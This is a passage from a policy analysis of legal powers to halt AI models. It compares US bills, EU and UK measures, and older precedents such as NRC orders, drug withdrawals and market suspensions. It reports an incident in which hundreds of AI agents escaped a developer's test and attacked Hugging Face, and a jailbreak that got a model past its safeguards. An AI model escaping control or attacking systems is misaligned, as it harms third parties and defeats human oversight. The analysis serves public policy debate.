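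The maximum fine is $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. DHS must offer a hearing before it imposes either fine. At the maximum rate, a year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion. A company that earned more than that from a model in a year would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. But DHS could also ask the attorney general to sue, and few companies would want to ignore a court order.

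### What the text leaves out

An order under H.R. 9917 has no expiry date. The bill sets no conditions for restarting and does not require DHS to state any, so a company could be offline without knowing what it has to fix. The bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order. DHS must report to Congress on the incident and its decision, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the department to publish it.

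DHS also has no power to order a halt before an incident occurs. The bill mentions "evidence of a credible risk" only in the part about the capabilities companies must maintain. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the section on emergency orders doesn't support that description.

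DHS might fill some of these gaps by rule. Lieu said on 1 December that Congress should set broad standards and leave agencies to carry them out, because detailed requirements could need revisiting as the technology changes (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). That argument makes sense for a list of technical capabilities, but it is a weaker reason to omit an expiry date, since a 30-day limit doesn't become obsolete when models improve.

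### Three cases

**The Hugging Face incident.** Broadband Breakfast identified two obstacles to using the bill here: the break-in began inside a test, and one of the models was unreleased. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the models got out. OpenAI could reply that the test was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

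Even if DHS won that argument, the bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others. DHS could probably have ordered OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which had customers, but not the unreleased model. That would be odd if the unreleased model was the more dangerous one.

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak behind the June order while looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, which is close to the bill's definition of red-teaming. There was no public evidence that anyone had used the technique to cause $100 million in damage. Fable had answered requests that Anthropic wanted it to refuse, but it had not resisted a shutdown. DHS could try to call those answers an unintended goal, but the bill's testing exclusion would still be an obstacle. The bill would therefore probably not have authorised a halt in June, despite what its sponsors said.

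The bill also wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again, because it leaves other federal powers in place.

Suppose a freight company manages its bookings with an AI agent built on a large developer's model. The agent starts cancelling valid shipments by mistake, and customers lose $10 million a day for 15 days, or $150 million in all.

This becomes a covered incident on the tenth day, when the damage reaches $100 million. An order that day could prevent at most $50 million of the loss. DHS could act sooner if the agent had ignored an instruction in a "high-stakes context", which counts as loss of control. An agent that tries to do the right job but does it badly may not meet that definition.

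The freight company doesn't offer the agent to anyone else, so it has no duty to report the problem. The developer has that duty, but it may not know what is happening inside a customer's business. If DHS found out, it could order the developer to suspend only the freight company's account.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a competing bill the same day. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) mostly concerns audits and transparency, but section 8 contains an emergency halt power much more detailed than Lieu's.

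The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The secretary could act before any harm occurred, and the power would cover a developer's internal use of a model and its sale to customers.

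An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lapses after 45 days at most. It must state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk.
3. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the application, share the information behind the order, and show "adequate evidence" for it.
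4. The secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.
5. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the stated conditions or the risk has passed.

Parts of this closely resemble the older powers. "Adequate evidence" is also the NRC's standard for an immediately effective order. The secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, just as the Supreme Court ruled in *Sloan* that the SEC could not issue repeat orders on the same facts. Final orders can still be renewed into a very long halt, but the secretary must publish each renewal and explain any redactions, and the developer can challenge it in court.

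The weak point is the first 45 days, because no court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The June order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, so a similar halt could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems aimed at orders like the one in June, but the government could avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as the risk Lutnick cited of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

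If the bill had applied to the June jailbreak, Anthropic's main defence would have become a legal question. Under the bill, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic could have cited that clause because it found that other models could do the same work. The other side could have cited the bill's separate exclusion for public information, which does not cover information available only from another foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model like Fable.

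The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This would provide some of the independent evidence that was missing in June. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum in Lieu's bill, but a wilful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

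### Testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a different approach in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing. Nobody could deploy a covered model, or release it as open source, without complying. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

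This is closer to a licence requirement than to an emergency power. But as Biometric Update describes it, the ban applies to developers that refuse to take part, so a developer that took part could apparently deploy a model even if it did badly in the tests. The department would use the results to draft for Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing or even nationalisation. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

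The models in the Hugging Face incident escaped during a developer's own evaluation, so testing before release would not have prevented it unless the government had taken charge of the testing. Such testing might have helped with Fable, although the government had reportedly tested that model.

### Powers in Europe and Britain

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Article 93 of its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. The act scheduled these fines to start on 2 August 2026.

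The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can act first but must then hear the provider as soon as possible. Article 93 sets no time limit for a restriction and no conditions for ending one.

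In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel told the Commons on 2 June 2026 that there was "no big red button" for a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His proposed clause, published in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let ministers make regulations giving themselves a "last-resort" power to shut down a data centre or an AI system it runs. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a compromise of important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

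Sobel's clause covers several things that Lieu's bill omits. The regulations would have to require regular emergency exercises. They would also have to require an incident report and preventive measures before a data centre could reopen. The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days. The High Court could award compensation, although the clause mentions this only for cases where officials step in to enforce the rules.

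Closing a whole data centre may also stop unrelated services in the same building, and it can't stop a model hosted abroad from serving British customers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported a related criticism, that Britain also needs to depend less on foreign technology. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, which suggests the Commons had not adopted Sobel's version.

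The table shows whether each law or proposal would probably have allowed a halt in the three cases:

| | Hugging Face incident | June jailbreak | $150 million shipping failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Perhaps, for the released model only | Probably not | Yes, once losses reach $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act | If the models might go on to do far worse | If the jailbreak created a risk of catastrophe | Probably not |
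| UK amendment | Probably not | No, because no network was compromised | Only if it put essential services at risk |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps, for a model on the EU market | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The EU's power is the most flexible because its trigger is vague. The two US bills would complement each other fairly well, since Lieu's is triggered by events and the FRONTIER Act by predictions. But if Congress passed both as written, two departments could give orders about the same model, with different deadlines and courts.

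### Support, criticism and prospects

Supporters of H.R. 9917 mostly argue for requiring an off switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees that a developer can shut its system down when it malfunctions. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have that ability. The poll is weak evidence of support for the more contentious half of the bill, which lets the government decide when to use the switch.

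TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the reasonable concern that businesses relying on a model could lose it overnight. The bill directs DHS to consider backups but does not require developers to provide them. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* warned that developers might find a kill switch difficult to implement.

According to The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch*, some in the industry argue that any slowdown imposed on US companies would help Chinese developers, who wouldn't stop. This is a stronger objection to a general pause than to Lieu's bill, which allows an order only after something has gone wrong with a particular system. A company could still lose its customers under a long order with no expiry date. The Logic also reported that the Trump administration had been playing down talk abroad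 that it holds an AI kill switch. Foreign customers had seen in June how quickly Washington could cut them off.

Congress has shown little urgency. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own bill to make developers build in a shutdown mechanism. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators of both parties expected no progress on it or on other AI bills. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

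The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democrats, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The main dispute has been about state laws. The original text would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. According to a summary that Trahan released on 19 November, the revised text would let states keep stricter rules, but the sponsors had not published that text by the end of the month.

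Lieu's bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at that point. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu will then chair the House Democratic caucus, and his party will control the House. He also plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of 2026.

### The NSA's reported request

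While these bills were pending, the government reportedly asked for another halt. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency feared that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet. Any further work was to go through a small team at each company that coordinated with the NSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

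Faisal wrote that, as of 4 December, neither the agency nor either company had publicly confirmed or denied it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and denying that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

If the reports are right, this was a requested halt, like the Japanese prime minister's request to close Hamaoka. It concerned research, so there was no product to take offline and the public would not have noticed a pause. Secrecy may be justified, because a detailed public order could help attackers find weaknesses. But it makes it hard to know what the NSA asked for, whether the companies agreed and when any restriction would end.

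H.R. 9917 would not apply, because nothing in the reports resembles a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act might apply, since searching for weaknesses with an unreleased model is an internal use. Its ban on other federal restrictions covers "any action" that has the purpose or effect of limiting such use because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a request might count as such an action. But the developer would have to sue to enforce the ban, and a company that has chosen to cooperate with the NSA is unlikely to do so.

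## How far the precedents carry over to deployed AI

A deployed AI model differs greatly from a reactor, a pill or a share. The table compares four of the older halt powers with the June 2026 letter and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), using the seven questions asked about any halt.

| | NRC order | Imminent hazard clause | SEC ten-day suspension | Circuit breaker | June 2026 letter | H.R. 9917 |
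|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The NRC, usually through a senior official | The health secretary in person | The SEC | Nobody on the day | The commerce secretary signed, but other officials could | DHS, after consulting two other officials |
| On what trigger? | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or a wilful violation | An imminent hazard to public health | The SEC's opinion that investors and the public need it | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A covered incident has occurred |
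| With what evidence? | "Adequate evidence", if challenged | No set standard | No set standard | The index itself | No set standard | No set standard |
| How narrow? | One plant | One drug, with time to switch | One security | The whole stock market | Two models, all foreign users | Anything from one account to the whole system |
| How long? | Until lifted | Until proceedings end | 10 business days | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Until further notice | No limit |
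| Who reviews it? | A presiding officer, then the commissioners | An expedited hearing, and the courts | The courts, usually after it has expired | Nobody | Almost nobody | DHS within about a week, then a court with no deadline |
| What allows a restart? | Usually, repairs or checks that the order lists | The outcome of the hearing | Expiry | Expiry | Nothing stated at first | Nothing stated |

Neither AI power has a time limit or conditions for restarting. Congress could add both to H.R. 9917 in a few sentences, but the differences between AI and the older products are harder to address.

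### Models that nobody can switch off

The older powers depend on somebody being able to carry out the order. Anthropic could carry out such an order because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can copy, and nobody keeps count of the copies. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA knew how much elixir Massengill had distributed, so inspectors could work out how much was still missing.

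It is hard to confirm that even one company has deleted a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a company can copy a model's weights quickly, and that further training can make a derived model difficult to recognise. When the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete its face recognition models, it relied on the company's sworn statement to confirm the deletion.

US officials also have little control over foreign models. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the best Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. A halt could therefore push Fable's users towards products that no US agency can repair, monitor or stop. It would also restrict developers that had kept control of their models but not those that had given it up.

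This objection is weaker for the most capable models. Halting Mythos would have removed an ability that was hard to get elsewhere, but halting Fable achieved much less, if Anthropic's tests of rival models were sound.

For open-weight models, the government would have to act before publication, as Maldonado recommends in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. That would be closer to drug approval than to an emergency power. After publication, an agency could still limit the damage by giving orders to intermediaries. Perez describes how the European Court of Justice did this in 2014, when it made Google remove certain links from searches for a person's name, although the newspaper page stayed online. Similar orders to model-sharing websites and cloud companies could make a dangerous model harder to find and to run on a large scale, but they would not affect copies that people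 had already downloaded and could run themselves.

H.R. 9917 gives DHS no such power over intermediaries. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service "or other similar mechanism", which probably leaves out a developer that only publishes weights. The bill would require DHS to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions each year, so DHS might extend the bill's coverage.

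Even a hosted model can leave unfinished work behind when it is halted, because an agent may already have sent instructions to other computers or scheduled tasks that will run without it. Perez compares this to shutting down a refinery, where operators must shut down equipment in the right order, and cites a railway accident as a warning. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and switched off the engine, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and as the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Chemical plants deal with this problem by designing the shutdown sequence in advance, and AI developers could do the same for agents that run important systems.

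### What customers lost in June

Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the June order by calling AI as essential as electricity (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). If he is right, the closest precedent is the idling of Japan's reactors, which mostly harmed people who had no part in the dispute.

The best measurement so far suggests that programmers, at least, lost little from the suspension. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days. They almost completely stopped using it within a day of the order. About three quarters of the code changes they proposed during the suspension named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

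Hua then checked what share of the developers' proposed changes became part of a project within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, but the range of uncertainty ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so Fable may have had no effect. The developers proposed about five changes a day during the suspension, slightly more than before Fable's release. After Fable came back, they named it in only 27% of their changes.

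This was an easy test, though, because three days is too short a time to build a business around a model. More than 92% of the developers' changes had been accepted before Fable existed, so the acceptance rate had little room to improve. It is also a poor measure of quality, because developers had approved 95% of the changes themselves in a sample that Hua checked. The June halt left Opus 4.8 running, so it provides no evidence about an order covering every leading model, which might do far more damage, as closing almost all of Japan's reactors did.

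Computer security teams probably lost more, because these models were unusually good at finding flaws. In an open letter quoted in Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, security leaders complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The EU's cybersecurity agency had secured access to Mythos 5 only in early June, according to the German Marshall Fund. A British MP, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable, but the model was only three days old, so hospitals were unlikely to depend on it yet.

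The order did more damage to allies' trust. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). G7 leaders discussed AI in France that week, and *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the Western allies as unsettled. Four months later, the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute was still arguing that the country needed its own AI because foreign systems could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

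Europe was already worried about American technology before the June order. Nine days earlier, the European Commission had published a plan to reduce Europe's dependence, and Nolan reports that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology from outside the bloc. But foreign customers now know that the US government is willing to cut them off. They have no vote in US elections, and an American agency has little reason to consider their losses.

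Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier. Maldonado expects careful buyers to do so, though she calls it "a real tax on productivity". Officials can also reduce the harm by exempting the users who need a product most. Califano planned to do this for phenformin from the start, whereas Lutnick did it for Mythos only after two weeks. An agency that already had a list of critical users could exempt them on the first day.

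### How much evidence should be enough

Califano had estimates of deaths per 1,000 users, the NRC could estimate the chance of a strong earthquake, and a stock market circuit breaker needs only an index. There is no comparable measure of an AI model's danger. In June, the government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same report.

A jailbreak alone should not be enough to trigger a halt. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic argued that this standard would stop almost every new release, because no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since its own model had been jailbroken. But if every model can be jailbroken, finding a jailbreak does not help officials tell the dangerous models from the rest.

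When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It asks:

1. How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
2. How many different harmful tasks does it help with?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

These are sensible questions, and a regulator could adopt them. The industry should not have the final say on the scores, since a developer could lose its product over a high score. The scale is also designed for cases where people misuse a model, so it would be little help if a model escaped from a test.

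The first question involves comparing a model with its rivals. Before the government restricts a hosted US model, Maldonado wants it to show that open-weight and foreign models lack the same ability. Drug regulators make similar comparisons. The FDA's case against phenformin relied partly on evidence that it was much deadlier than other widely used drugs with fatal side effects.

As a strict rule, however, this would go too far. Suppose five companies sell models that can all help with the same serious attack. Each company could point to the other four, and the government could never halt any of the models, even if halting all five would remove most of the danger. It makes more sense to treat rival models as evidence of how much good a halt would do, and to let one order cover several models.

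An order covering a whole group needs evidence about every member. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. As Perez recounts, a federal court blocked this "blanket moratorium" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The NRC had a better case in March 1979, because Stone and Webster had confirmed that it used the faulty program at the reactors the NRC closed.

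Evidence about AI can be gathered faster, because the same test can be run quickly on many models. Anthropic tried the one exploit in the Amazon report on eight other models within about two weeks, whereas phenformin took years to assess. If better evidence is only days away, an agency can reasonably act on "adequate evidence" for a short time and then need much more to continue. Broader orders should also require more evidence, because a mistaken order does far more harm when it affects hundreds of millions of users than when it affects one account.

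Some cases don't need an order at first. Maldonado suggests handling jailbreaks the way security researchers handle software flaws. The government would tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence, set a deadline for repairing the safeguards, and escalate only if the repair failed. This would suit a jailbreak that attackers haven't found yet, but it would be much too slow for a model that was already attacking somebody.

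Perez had language models from two laboratories classify reports of harm from AI, and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where someone could have stopped it, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. This suggests that a new legal power to halt AI would be of limited use against agents unless developers also built reliable ways to stop them. The figures don't show that a halt was justified in each case, since some of the harms may have been small or already over.

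The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 shows that regulators can handle a software fault in a product already in use, although they acted late. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 killed 346 people. According to Perez, China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, waited until 13 March. Its order took effect immediately, before investigators had established a cause, but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. The fault was in how a flight control program interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so replacing a broken part would not have fixed it. The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return and required proof of the repairs first. In November 2020 it lifted the order and published a list of changes, including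 new software, that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. An AI regulator could do the same for a defined fault, but it would have to decide how much retesting each model update needs, and AI models are updated far more often than airliners.

### A department, a commission or a technical body

No agency could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face in time. Perez cites later investigations that found about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the test and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's own security team stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. As at Knight Capital, the people running the systems had to act first. A government halt power matters mainly when a company can't see the danger or doesn't want to stop.

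Both US bills would give the power to a department whose head the president can fire at will. There is a good case for this, because a halt can affect national security, foreign relations and a large part of the economy, and voters can hold a president responsible for it. A cabinet secretary can also see classified intelligence and consult other departments quickly.

The danger is favouritism. A president could use the power against a company he dislikes, as some observers suspected in June, or spare one he likes. Sparing a company would be harder to correct, because a court usually has nothing to review when officials decide not to issue an order.

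An independent commission used to be the standard answer. Congress gave its members fixed terms and barred the president from dismissing them without good cause, a design the Supreme Court had accepted since *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. The Court overruled that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic. The case began when President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause, part of what the ABA Journal described as an effort to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

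The majority reasoned that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. An agency exercises that power when it enforces a law against private parties, and ordering a company to switch off its model would surely qualify. The same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal without cause because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission could not claim.

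Earlier in the case, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The ruling probably also affects the NRC, whose commissioners have similar protection. The older agencies may therefore be less independent now than when they built much of the record described here.

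Congress can still control how a commission decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, so that the president's party would need support from the other party. Dodd-Frank already requires two-thirds votes before the government takes over a large financial company. But if the rule counted only members in office, a president who can dismiss the minority members could get around it. If it required a share of all seats, vacancies could block every halt, including urgent ones.

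A technical body would be a more practical check. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models, and its staff examined Fable's safeguards. CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order, so it isn't independent either. But Congress could bar a secretary from halting a model for more than a few days without a written finding from the testers, and require the secretary to publish as much of the finding as security allowed. The public could then see if a secretary went against the evidence. Testers should not make the whole decision, because they are no better than anyone else at judging how much disruption a hospital or an ally should accept.

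### Whether a halt restrains speech

*Ewing* and the other cases that allow a halt before a hearing concern property. AI models produce text, and people use them to write, so a developer or its customers could argue that a halt also violates the First Amendment. US courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which stops speech before anyone has judged it unlawful.

The nearest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 that software could be protected speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) regard the case as a weak guide to AI because it was about academic work and never produced a binding precedent on appeal. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and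 the text that people create with it, but not its weights.

If they are right, the legal standard depends largely on what an order stops. Banning researchers from publishing a method would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Restricting access to a model would more likely count as an administrative restraint, which courts sometimes allow. The government could also argue that it was trying to stop a tool from breaking into computers, not to suppress anyone's opinions. Customers could still write what they liked with another model or without one.

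Administrative restraints need safeguards, however. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required any restraint before a court ruling to be brief and the ruling to be prompt. Neither the June letter nor either US bill guarantees a prompt ruling, so all three could be vulnerable to legal challenge if judges decided that halting a model restrains speech. A deadline for the court to rule, more realistic than the 24 hours in Dodd-Frank, would make a halt easier to defend.

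### Whether the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". A developer that has spent billions on a model might argue that an order to switch the model off is such a taking.

A developer's claim for compensation would probably fail against a temporary halt. During the Second World War, the US government closed most of the country's gold mines to free workers and equipment for other mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The Atomic Energy Act similarly distinguishes operating an owner's plant from closing it. A developer would have a better claim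 if officials took its model and used it themselves, or if a nominally temporary order lasted until the model was worthless, which could happen within a year or two because newer models replace old ones so quickly.

Congress could still choose to compensate halted companies, as Germany did for part of its permanent nuclear phase-out. Paying for every halt would make officials reluctant to use the power and reward developers for carelessness. A narrower scheme could cover the direct losses of a company that had met its safety duties and was halted on evidence that later proved wrong. Customers would probably need their own insurance, because the losses from halting a widely used model could far exceed what an agency could budget for.
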